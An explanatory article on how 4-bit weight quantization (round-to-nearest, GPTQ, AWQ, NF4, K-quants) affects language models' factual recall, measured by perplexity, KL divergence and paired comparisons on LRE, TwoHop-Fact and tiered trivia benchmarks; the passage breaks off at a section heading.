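# Does 4-bit quantization harm factual recall and grammar in language models, and does the harm differ across languages?

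## How 4-bit quantization works and how its damage is measured

Quantization compresses a trained language model by storing its numbers in fewer bits. Developers have usually published models at 16 bits per number. A 4-bit version takes up roughly a quarter of the memory, so a mid-sized model fits on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Kurt notes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) that most deployments of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own machine, use quantized files rather than the 16-bit originals.

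The saving introduces errors, because the coarser numbers usually differ slightly from the originals. Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter and where they show up. They could lead to lost facts, invented answers or bad grammar, or have almost no effect. It is also unclear whether they affect people who write to the model in Turkish or Finnish more than people who write in English.

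### Tokens, weights and the output layer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

The model passes the incoming tokens through a few dozen layers to produce those probabilities. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. The final layer, called the output layer, turns the last activations into one score per vocabulary entry, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. An "8B" model has about eight billion weights. Usually no single weight holds a fact or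 a rule of grammar. Recalling that Canberra is the capital of Australia depends on the combined effect of a great many weights, so nobody can predict from the rounding errors alone what a model will get wrong.

### Rounding to a handful of values

Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest, uses fifteen of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. It takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value, and divides by 7 to get a scale:

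scale = max|w| / 7  
stored integer = round(w / scale)  
restored weight = scale × stored integer

Suppose a group contains the four weights 0.70, −0.21, 0.04 and 0.33. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −2.1, 0.4 and 3.3, which round to 7, −2, 0 and 3. Multiplying these by the scale gives restored weights of 0.70, −0.20, 0 and 0.30, a tolerable error. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would be 1.0, and three of the four original weights would round to 0.

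| Original weight | Restored, scale 0.10 | Restored with 7.0 in the group, scale 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| −0.21 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 7.0 | – | 7.0 |

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in general terms, with one outlier stretching the range and leaving most of the available values unused. The usual remedy is to divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its block. Kurt notes that, away from the extremes, rounding errors spread evenly over one step of the grid, so their variance is the step squared divided by 12. Halving the largest weight in a block therefore halves the step and cuts the variance to a quarter, the same reduction as adding one bit.

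Eight billion weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4.0 GB at 4 bits, but the scales also need space. One 16-bit scale for every block of 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, which brings the 4-bit total to about 4.1 GB. Blocks of 32 add half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 GB.

Implementations differ slightly. Some divide by 8 instead of the 7 in the formula above. Others store an offset along with the scale, so the grid can run from the smallest weight in the block to the largest instead of being symmetric around zero.

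### GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 and K-quants

Several methods improve on plain rounding, and their inventors have mostly judged them by perplexity. To compute it, one runs a text through the model, notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the geometric mean of those probabilities and inverts it:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing evenly among eight tokens. Lower is better.

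**GPTQ** (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a model's weights layer by layer. For each layer, it looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the layer's original and new outputs, where X is the layer's inputs when sample text runs through the model. The algorithm rounds one column of weights, computes the error, and shifts all the unrounded columns to cancel as much of that error as possible. How far each column shifts depends on how the inputs vary together. Suppose two weights, 0.34 and 0.33, always receive the same input, and the scale is 0.10. Plain rounding turns both into 0.30, so their sum falls from 0.67 to 0.60. GPTQ rounds 0.34 to 0.30, adds the missing 0.04 to the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.40. The sum is now 0.70, an error of 0.03 instead of 0.07.

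The sample text is called calibration text. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of English web pages. On OPT-175B, a large model at the time, 4-bit GPTQ raised perplexity only from 8.34 to 8.37, while round-to-nearest raised it to 10.54. Both methods used one scale per row of the weight table. Using a separate scale for each small block of weights narrows the gap considerably.

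**AWQ** (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Quantizing the model OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping at 16 bits the 1% of weight channels that multiply the largest activations lowered it to 11.39. Choosing the channels with the largest weights instead barely helped (22.37). So a weight's importance depends mostly on the size of its typical input.

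Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit numbers in one table is awkward for the hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by some factor before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by the same factor. With a scale of 0.10, the weight 0.04 from the example above rounds to zero, and if its input is typically 50, the layer loses a contribution of 2.0. If the weight is doubled to 0.08, it rounds to 0.10, and with the input halved to 25 the contribution becomes 2.5, so the error is 0.5 instead of 2.0. Larger factors eventually do more harm than good because the enlarged weights begin to set the scale of their whole group. On OPT-6.7B, perplexity rose from 11.92 with a factor of 2 to 12.36 with a factor of 4. AWQ therefore searches for a suitable set of factors in each layer.

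AWQ also needs calibration text, but only to measure the average size of the activations. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of text by calibrating on medical abstracts and evaluating on company emails, and the other way round. Compared with matching text, mismatched text raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points with GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ. The test used 3-bit quantization on one old model, and the paper was written to promote AWQ, but there is a plausible mechanism: the quantizer is not penalized for errors on inputs that never occur in the calibration text. Later experiments test whether calibrating on English text harms other languages.

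The differences between the methods are modest at 4 bits with groups of 128 weights. For Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits, 5.73 with round-to-nearest, 5.69 with GPTQ and 5.60 with AWQ.

**NF4**, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in *QLoRA* and distribute in the bitsandbytes library, changes the spacing of the grid. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so an evenly spaced grid has many values where few weights lie. NF4 places its sixteen values, one of which is exactly zero, so that each should receive about the same share of weights from a bell curve. The values are therefore close together near zero and further apart towards the ends. The method divides each block of 64 weights by its largest absolute value, called the scale, and rounds each result to the nearest grid value. It needs no calibration text, because the grid is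 the same for every model. Storing a 32-bit scale per block would add half a bit per weight, so Dettmers and colleagues quantize the scales too, which reduces the overhead to about an eighth of a bit.

**K-quants** are a family of formats in GGUF, the file type of llama.cpp. The 4-bit format, Q4_K, groups weights into super-blocks of 256, each split into eight sub-blocks of 32. Each sub-block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and each super-block has two 16-bit numbers that rescale these 6-bit values (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *QATFactory*). Including the scales and offsets, Q4_K uses 4.5 bits per weight. By default, llama.cpp picks the scales that minimise the squared difference between the original and restored weights, so it needs no calibration text.

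"4-bit" is a loose label, since the popular variant Q4_K_M keeps most tables of weights at 4 bits but some key ones at 6, as the *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes. *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance* (Davidsson and Nugues, 2026) lists a Q4_K file of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 at 5.0 GB, nearly a gigabyte more than the arithmetic for groups of 128 would suggest. Many quantizers also leave the output layer unquantized. Frantar and colleagues, for example, kept it at 16 bits.

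All four methods compress only the weights. Recent graphics chips can also use 4-bit activations, which is faster but much riskier. Xu and colleagues rounded both the weights and activations of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B model to the 4-bit MXFP4 format. With plain rounding, the model's average score over eight benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 44.3. That drop is a poor predictor of the harm from weight-only quantization, which Xu and colleagues describe as often still adequate at 4 bits.

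### Models published in 4 bits

Some recent open-weight models have no published 16-bit version to compare with the 4-bit one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company carried out the later stages of training with over 90% of the parameters already in MXFP4. These parameters belong to the models' experts, which are parallel sub-networks of which only a few run for any one token. MXFP4 stores each weight as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by a power of two shared by a block of 32 weights, and uses 4.25 bits per weight.

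Kimi (2026) reports the same approach for K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose training took quantization into account from the first round of fine-tuning onward, with weights in MXFP4. On the model's Hugging Face page, one user asked whether the company would release the 16-bit original, and another replied that for models like these, the 4-bit version may itself be the original.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on another large Chinese model, describes training software that keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights, rounds it to 4 bits before each computation, and applies the resulting corrections to the master copy. The company therefore has more precise weights, but they would be an odd baseline because training improved the model's behaviour with the rounded ones. Newer work instead uses the published model as the reference. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), for example, compresses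 a DeepSeek and a MiniMax model further and compares the results with the quantized originals.

The harm from 4-bit precision is hard to measure experimentally in such models, because someone would have to train an equivalent 16-bit model for comparison. Researchers can measure the harm from post-training quantization, where the 16-bit original is available.

### Facts, inventions and grammar

Perplexity combines everything that helps a model predict text into a single number. Researchers have to test abilities separately to learn what a user would notice, and three of these abilities are easy to confuse.

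Factual recall means producing a fact that the prompt does not contain. A model asked for the capital of Australia has to supply "Canberra" from its weights. If the prompt includes an encyclopedia article on Australia, the model can read the answer there, even if the fact is missing from its weights.

Hallucination is the assertion of something false or nonexistent. It overlaps with failed recall, but a model that answers "I don't know" has failed to recall without inventing anything. Quantization could therefore lower recall without changing the hallucination rate, if the model declined to answer more often. Studies also measure different things under the name "hallucination". Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, test for it with TruthfulQA, which supplies several answers to each question, and score the model by how much probability it gives to the true ones. This measures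 resistance to popular misconceptions, not how often a model makes up something like a book title when it writes freely.

Syntactic competence is command of the rules for combining words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Whether a sentence is grammatical does not determine whether it is true. Quantization might harm syntactic competence and factual recall differently, because subject-verb agreement appears in almost every English sentence of a model's training text, while an obscure date of birth may appear only a few times. This is a guess until someone tests it. Researchers test grammar with pairs of sentences or with small classifiers applied to a model's internal states.

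### KL divergence

Perplexity has a second weakness as a measure of damage. It looks only at the probability of the token that actually came next, and it averages, so a quantized model that has become worse on some tokens and better on others can end up where it began. KL divergence compares the two models directly. At each position in a text it takes the original model's probability p and the quantized model's probability q for every token in the vocabulary, and computes

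KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

and then averages over positions. It is zero only if the two models agree completely.

For example, suppose only two continuations are possible, and the original model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the quantized model gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.09. Xu and colleagues measured similar average divergences for llama.cpp's Q4_K format on Wikipedia text, with 0.063 for Qwen3-8B and 0.084 for Qwen3.5-9B.

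These values predict performance only loosely. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B fell by 4.0 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 8.6. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, they fell by 4.0 and 16.0 points. The AIME has only thirty problems, so 16 points is about five problems, and some of the difference between the models may be chance. The divergence also doesn't show whether the most likely token has changed. In the example above, the favoured continuation stays the same although the divergence is 0.09. If quantization had instead changed a split of 52% to 48% into 48% to 52%, the divergence would be only 0.003, but a program that always picks the more likely token would now give the other answer.

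### Three ways to state a loss

Most studies report accuracy before and after, and the loss can look large or small depending on the scale. The plainest scale is percentage points, the original score minus the new one. A relative loss divides those points by the original score. A third option divides them by the margin above chance, which is the part of the score that guessing cannot explain:

loss relative to the margin above chance = (before − after) / (before − chance)

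Lee and colleagues quantized Meta's Llama models with a GPTQ variant and tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Before | After | Points lost | Relative to score | Relative to margin above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.44 | 40.20 | 5.2 | 11.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.59 | 57.90 | 1.7 | 2.8% | 4.9% |
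| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.20 | 81.63 | 0.6 | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The smallest model loses the most on every scale. Its five-point drop is a quarter of its accuracy above chance, so the loss seems more serious on that scale than in raw points.

The choice of measure matters most in comparisons between languages, because models usually start from a lower score in languages with little training text. If a model drops from 80% to 76% in English and from 35% to 31% in Bangla on a four-option test, it loses four percentage points in both. The loss is 5% of the original score in English and 11% in Bangla, but 7% and 40% of the margin above chance. An author could accurately report either that the harm is equal or that it is more than five times as large in Bangla.

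When the original score is close to 25, the margin above chance is so small that dividing by it turns ordinary noise into very large percentages. Percentage points understate the harm in that case, because a model that barely beats guessing has almost nothing left to lose and so looks robust. When answers are free text, guessing scores close to zero, so the second and third columns of losses are nearly the same. When the model chooses between two sentences, chance is 50%.

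### Comparing answers one by one

Researchers normally give the original and quantized models the same test, so they can compare results question by question, which is more precise than comparing two overall scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. After quantization, the model gets 60 wrong that it had right before, and 50 right that it had wrong. The number of correct answers falls by 10, so accuracy falls by 1.0 percentage point.

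We can judge whether that fall could be chance from the questions whose result changed. The standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of their number divided by the total number of questions, here √110 / 1,000, or about 1.05 percentage points. A fall of 1.0 point is therefore compatible with no real loss, and also with a real loss of three points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two runs as separate samples would give a larger standard error, around 2 points for an accuracy near 70%. Many published differences between quantization methods are about one point, on tests of about 1,000 questions.

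Meanwhile, 110 answers, 11% of the test, changed, with 60 going from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The 50 gains don't help a user who relied on one of the 60 lost answers. Lee and colleagues credit Dutta and colleagues (2024) with proposing such "flips" as a separate measure.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that quantization can flip many of a model's answers without significantly changing its overall score. They quantized ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in five ways each, four of them with 4-bit weights, and compared the 50 resulting models with the originals on 13 tests of social bias. To check whether a change in an overall bias score could be due to chance, they randomly swapped before-and-after answers a thousand times and counted how often this produced a change at least as large.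 After correction for the number of comparisons, only 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were statistically significant. Where the overall score had not changed significantly, 13 to 14% of answers still flipped between biased and unbiased on two of the multiple-choice tests, as did 21% on a test with free conversation.

The 21% figure is less reliable than the multiple-choice figures. In free text, a single different token early on can change the rest of the reply. Another language model, Llama Guard 3, judged each reply, and Hua and colleagues found its judgements unreliable on two of the other free-text tests. For the multiple-choice tests, they compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, so the results did not depend on the wording of a reply or on a judge.

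The original models' uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as their confident ones. On a test where the models chose "can't tell" with near certainty, fewer than 1% of answers changed. This fits the example of the near-tie between 52% and 48%. It also suggests that answers would become unstable first on facts a model has learned poorly and in languages it handles poorly, although Hua and colleagues tested neither.

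They did break their results down by social group. Bias grew by up to 18.6% for some groups and shrank by up to 14.1% for others, although the average was neutral. An average over many languages can likewise hide opposite changes in individual languages.

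## Recall of common facts in Llama and Qwen models

An early test found large losses in factual recall, even though it used 8 bits and not 4. In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) gave two sizes of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, about 34,000 sentences such as "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ..." (Florence). After quantization, the smaller BERT's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 11.5%, and the larger one's fell from 30.5% to 4.4%. Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama, fell from 76.6% to 52.1% on a set of yes/no questions, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%.

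Namburi and colleagues also quantized parts of the models separately. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token on its own. Rounding only the attention modules left the smaller BERT at 29.9%, while rounding only the feed-forward networks lowered it to 16.6%. The feed-forward networks have three times as many weights, but the loss was 37 times as large, so they seem to be more sensitive to rounding per weight. At least one model didn't fit this pattern. Rounding either part alone lowered ALBERT-large, a variant of BERT, from 22.1% to almost zero.

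The crude quantization method probably caused most of the harm. It rounded the activations as well as the weights, and it used no calibration text. Later experiments that rounded only the weights to 8 bits found almost no loss.

### 9,696 one-step questions

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at 7 and 14 billion weights, with copies in which only the weights were quantized, using bitsandbytes, GPTQ and AWQ. An earlier version of the paper also covered Qwen2.5 at 32 and 72 billion weights.

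The questions come from LRE, a dataset that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) built for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. It contains 9,696 English facts of 26 types, such as a musician's instrument or a company's headquarters. The model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "Miles Davis plays the", and has to complete it from memory with "trumpet".

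| Model | Full precision | bitsandbytes 8-bit | GPTQ 8-bit | bitsandbytes 4-bit | GPTQ 4-bit | AWQ 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 77.6 | 76.9 | – | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 25.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.7 |

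Wang and colleagues label the Llama GPTQ result as 8-bit, but it almost certainly belongs in the 4-bit column. The only GPTQ copy of Llama in their list of models is 4-bit. Its score is also 6.2 points below the original's, close to AWQ's loss of 5.8, while the other copies labeled 8-bit GPTQ are all within 0.1 points of their originals. Read as an 8-bit result, the score would suggest that 8-bit GPTQ harms Llama badly.

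At 8 bits, the models lost almost nothing. At 4 bits, most lost between one and six points. Chance can't explain the typical loss. Qwen2.5-7B's smallest 4-bit loss is 2.5 points, and the standard error would be only about 0.45 points even if a fifth of its answers had changed. The 25.2% figure for Qwen2.5-14B is an exception, and other results in the same paper suggest that rounding is not the cause.

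Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that smaller models lose more. Doubling the size from 7B to 14B made no difference, as the 7B model lost 2.5 points with bitsandbytes and 2.7 with AWQ, and the 14B model lost 2.8 and 2.5. The two largest models lost less, between 1.0 and 2.0 points, but the 72B model was no more robust than the 32B one. The biggest gap is between families. Llama3-8B lost 5.4 to 6.2 points, about twice as much as the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It also lost a larger share of its correct answers, 7 to 8% compared with 4 to 5%.

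Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, found a similar gap in newer models, which they quantized to 4 bits themselves using GPTQ. They took the facts that each model recalled at 16 bits and counted how many the 4-bit copy got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2,116 of 7,777 facts, or 27%. Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each lost about 12%. These percentages are higher than Wang's partly because they leave out the facts that only the quantized copy got right.

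Gemma recalled 6,375 facts, far more than Qwen3 or Mistral, but the share it lost was no larger than theirs. This is evidence against the idea that Llama loses more because it stores more facts in the same number of weights.

### Parents, chief executives and capital cities

The average conceals large differences between types of fact. For the 14B model, the table below leaves out the GPTQ copy.

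| Fact asked for | Questions | 7B, full precision | 7B, three 4-bit copies | 14B, full precision | 14B, two 4-bit copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's mother | 994 | 39 | 32–34 | 59 | 49–53 |
| Person's father | 991 | 45 | 39–41 | 63 | 56–57 |
| Company's CEO | 298 | 49 | 39–46 | 58 | 54–57 |
| Athlete's position | 952 | 66 | 59–63 | 76 | 71–74 |
| Person's occupation | 821 | 33 | 30–34 | 47 | 45 |
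| Landmark's continent | 947 | 87 | 83–85 | 85 | 84–88 |
| Star's constellation | 362 | 85 | 84–85 | 87 | 87 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Questions about parents make up a fifth of the dataset but account for about half of the recall the 7B model lost with bitsandbytes. If Hernandez and colleagues had included more questions about capitals and fewer about parents, the same quantized model would have looked almost undamaged. The perfect score on capitals is also weak evidence, because there were only 24 questions and a model that had lost one capital in ten could still answer them all correctly by luck.

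The size of the drop may depend on how many answers are plausible. There are only seven continents, and a landmark's name often suggests the right one, so a model can still answer correctly after quantization has weakened its recall. A person's name reveals almost nothing about who their mother was. This may explain the results better than Wang and colleagues' view that the drop is most severe for types of fact where the original score left room for improvement. Their view fits parents and chief executives, but not occupations, where the 7B model scored only 33% before quantization and barely changed afterward. How obscure a fact is may also matter, but LRE doesn't measure it.

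Every version of Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, including the originals, scored 0% on the birth and election years of presidents. This is probably a scoring problem. Hernandez and colleagues score only the first token of an answer, and they left these questions out for a Llama model that splits years into single digits. This affects only 38 questions.

Quantization to 4 bits harms recall of exact wording more than recall of single facts. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports how far small models could continue passages from their training text. At full precision, a model with 410 million weights reproduced about 28 of 32 tokens on average before its first error, compared with about 12 in NF4. The loss at 8 bits was again close to zero. One wrong token ends an exact quotation, so small errors add up in a way they don't in a one-word answer.

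### Questions that need two facts

Some prompts require a model to combine facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall that Wonder's mother was Lula. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity, since his name links the two facts but never appears in the prompt. Their dataset, TwoHop-Fact, has 45,595 such prompts, each paired with a one-step version ("The mother of Stevie Wonder is").

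To test whether a model identifies the bridge entity, in this example Stevie Wonder, Yang and colleagues take the activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and pass them through the output layer, which normally predicts the next word. The entity recall score is the logarithm of the resulting probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". If the model is identifying the singer, the score should be higher for "Superstition" than for "Thriller". In Llama-2-7B, it was higher in up to 71% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

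Yang and colleagues measured the second step with a consistency score, which compares the model's predictions for the two-step and one-step prompts. When they artificially raised the entity recall score, the predictions became more alike in about 60% of cases. The effects for the first and second steps occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. So the models seem to use both steps, but not reliably.

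Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with quantized models and also measured how often the models answered correctly. Each cell gives this accuracy, in percent, for the first fact, the second fact and the full two-step question.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.03 / 39.07 / 20.61 | 35.23 / 40.45 / 24.72 | 7.79 / 21.39 / 4.45 |
| bitsandbytes 8-bit | 25.01 / 39.02 / 20.61 | 35.16 / 40.56 / 24.76 | 5.79 / 18.27 / 2.90 |
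| bitsandbytes 4-bit | 25.01 / 39.02 / 20.61 | 35.16 / 40.56 / 24.76 | 4.94 / 27.44 / 3.14 |
| GPTQ 8-bit | 24.76 / 39.15 / 20.55 | 35.16 / 39.55 / 24.61 | – |
| GPTQ 4-bit | 22.29 / 37.44 / 19.59 | 32.22 / 45.19 / 23.29 | 23.62 / 40.73 / 20.94 |
| AWQ 4-bit | 22.07 / 38.89 / 18.05 | 24.69 / 35.61 / 21.80 | 22.35 / 37.79 / 19.56 |

Several of these numbers can't be right. Llama's accuracy triples on the first fact and more than quadruples on the full question after quantization with GPTQ or AWQ, but rounding can't add facts to a model. On the LRE questions, the original Llama also did better than either Qwen model in the table, so it can probably recall more than 8% of these facts.

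The set-up probably caused the low scores. The three low-scoring versions seem to come from Meta's own files, because bitsandbytes rounds a model as it loads and the model list has no separate entry for the bitsandbytes copies. The two high-scoring versions are downloads from another publisher, TechxGenus. A difference in the accompanying settings, such as how the software prepares the prompt, could have lowered the first three scores. Any comparison of Llama's internal scores before and after quantization has the same problem.

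For each Qwen model, the 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes results are also identical to two decimals in all three columns. Two differently quantized copies of a model would be unlikely to match so exactly over 45,595 prompts, and the same pairs of copies differed by more than two points on LRE. Wang and colleagues may have tested one copy twice or duplicated a row by mistake.

The remaining comparisons are GPTQ and AWQ on the Qwen models, where the 4-bit copies scored 1.0 to 2.9 points lower on the full question. Scores on the separate facts changed inconsistently. AWQ lowered the 14B model's score on the first fact by 10.5 points, while GPTQ raised its score on the second by 4.7. TwoHop-Fact therefore gives little reason to think that 4-bit quantization damages two-step recall more than ordinary recall.

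### The collapse of one 14B copy

4-bit GPTQ quantization reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the LRE questions from 73.1% to 25.2%. The quantized model still named 79% of capitals and 92% of countries' languages, but only 2% of chief executives and 1% of people's mothers.

A damaged or badly converted checkpoint file could produce a collapse like this. For example, prats05 reports in *Model only outputs "!!!"* that a 2-bit model converted to the GPTQ format answered every prompt with the same three exclamation marks. The 14B copy was clearly not broken to that degree.

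The TwoHop-Fact results make a faulty file even less likely. On that dataset, the 14B GPTQ copy scored 32.2% on the first fact, 45.2% on the second and 23.3% on the full question, all close to or above the original's scores. In the earlier version of the paper, a 4-bit GPTQ copy of this model also scored 78.5% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, against 69.5% for the original. The list of models contains only one such copy. If Wang and colleagues used it throughout, the facts were still in the file and something went wrong in the LRE run.

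A software mismatch is one possible explanation. In its documentation, Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models, tells users of the GPTQ copies to install compatible versions of three packages. In late 2024, the Hugging Face page for *Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-GPTQ-Int4* had no open complaints about bad answers, but it had only two open threads, so this is weak evidence. Repeating the LRE questions with a fresh installation would probably show whether a mismatch is the cause.

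Isolated collapses also occur elsewhere, and not always at the lowest precision. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. A related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. These models were looking up answers in medical records, not recalling facts, but because Llama-3.1-70B did worse at 8 bits than at 4, the number of bits alone can't be the cause. For someone choosing a quantized model, a particular copy or installation that fails badly may be a bigger risk than the usual loss of a few points.

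### Where in the network the facts are lost

Wang and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the models, using a method from Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. A neuron here is a small unit within a layer that adds its own list of numbers to a running total. The output layer can turn that total into word probabilities at any point. A neuron's contribution is the amount by which it raises the logarithm of the right answer's probability:

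contribution = log p(answer | x + v) − log p(answer | x)

where x is the running total before the neuron acts and v is what the neuron adds. A neuron that raises the probability from 10% to 20% contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The scores do pick out neurons that matter. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons for each question, out of about 350,000 in Llama-7B, the average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%.

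Wang and colleagues found that contributions in the quantized models fell most in the last layers, but the rounding errors responsible may be in earlier layers. Yu and Ananiadou found that the neurons that contribute directly are all in the deep layers, so a loss can hardly show up anywhere else. They also describe earlier neurons that activate the deep ones. If rounding disturbs the earlier neurons, the deep ones will contribute less even if their own weights are intact.

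Zhou and colleagues tested more directly which layers cause the loss. They rounded the first layer to 4 bits, then the first two, and so on, keeping the remaining layers at 16 bits. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral, accuracy on the facts that the full 4-bit copy had lost fell sharply once the first few layers were rounded. In Qwen3 and Gemma, it fell evenly as more layers were rounded.

Whether feed-forward networks were more sensitive than attention modules, as Namburi and colleagues had reported, also depended on the model family. Llama-3.1 still recalled 54% of the lost facts when Zhou and colleagues rounded only its attention modules, but 38% when they rounded only its feed-forward networks. For Qwen3, the figures were nearly equal, at 47% and 49%.

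Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic internal changes at 4 or 8 bits. For instance, the number of neurons that stay almost inactive hardly changed. Recall can still get worse without such changes if the right answer narrowly misses first place. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern after 4-bit quantization, with the right answer usually remaining among the model's top five candidates.

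Such near misses should be easy to repair. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits recovered 68% of the lost facts and raised the average to only 4.25 bits per weight. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because Zhou and colleagues selected facts that had failed under one particular rounding. Almost any change to the weights would correct some near misses, and it could also cause errors on other facts that the 4-bit copy had got right.

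## Recall of obscure facts in 55 compressed copies of one model

The LRE questions aren't sorted by how well known the facts are, so they can't show whether quantization removes rare facts first. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested this with trivia questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The source is a company blog post about a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, but it covers 55 quantized copies of that model, while Wang and colleagues had at most five per model. Some copies came from Unsloth and Bartowski, two popular publishers of GGUF files, and Migdał made others with llama.cpp's own tool.

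### Seven tiers of trivia

The 1,400 questions come from a benchmark in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) for estimating the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. A model can't deduce when a particular museum opened, so it has to store the answer, and larger models can store more. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights.

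GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, most of them easy. Li took 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 345 ask about the work of individual computer scientists, and the remaining 97 are manual or supplementary additions. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, and tried to remove those where several people or places share a name.

Six reference models of increasing size determine the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if Qwen3-235B answers it correctly and Qwen3-32B doesn't. Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

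| Tier | Example | Answer | Qwen3.6 27B, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strait between Sicily and mainland Italy | Strait of Messina | 99.5% |
| 2 | Saturn's second-largest moon | Rhea | 97.5% |
| 3 | Composer of *Prince Igor* | Alexander Borodin | 78.5% |
| 4 | Highest mountain in Oceania | Puncak Jaya | 38% |
| 5 | Founding year of the Norwegian Olympic Museum | 1997 | 10% |
| 6 | Research field of Myung Hoon Sunwoo | Computer architecture | 3% |
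| 7 | Opening year of a bridge in El Brull, Spain | 1901 | 4% |

So the tiers measure how hard a question is for certain models, and only indirectly how rare the fact is. The four smallest reference models are all from the Qwen family, and Qwen3.6 27B is slightly smaller than the Qwen model that separates the third and fourth tiers. Part of the steep fall between those tiers therefore probably comes from how the questions were sorted.

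Li uses another language model to mark the answers. A correct answer gets one point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" gets zero. For the questions about scientists, naming the right field gets half a point, and full credit also requires something specific, such as a paper or a co-author. The overall score is the average of the seven tiers, about 47% for Qwen3.6 27B at full precision. Because refusals and wrong answers both get zero, a lower score doesn't show whether a quantized copy has started to decline questions or to make up answers.

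### Accuracy from 16 bits down to 2

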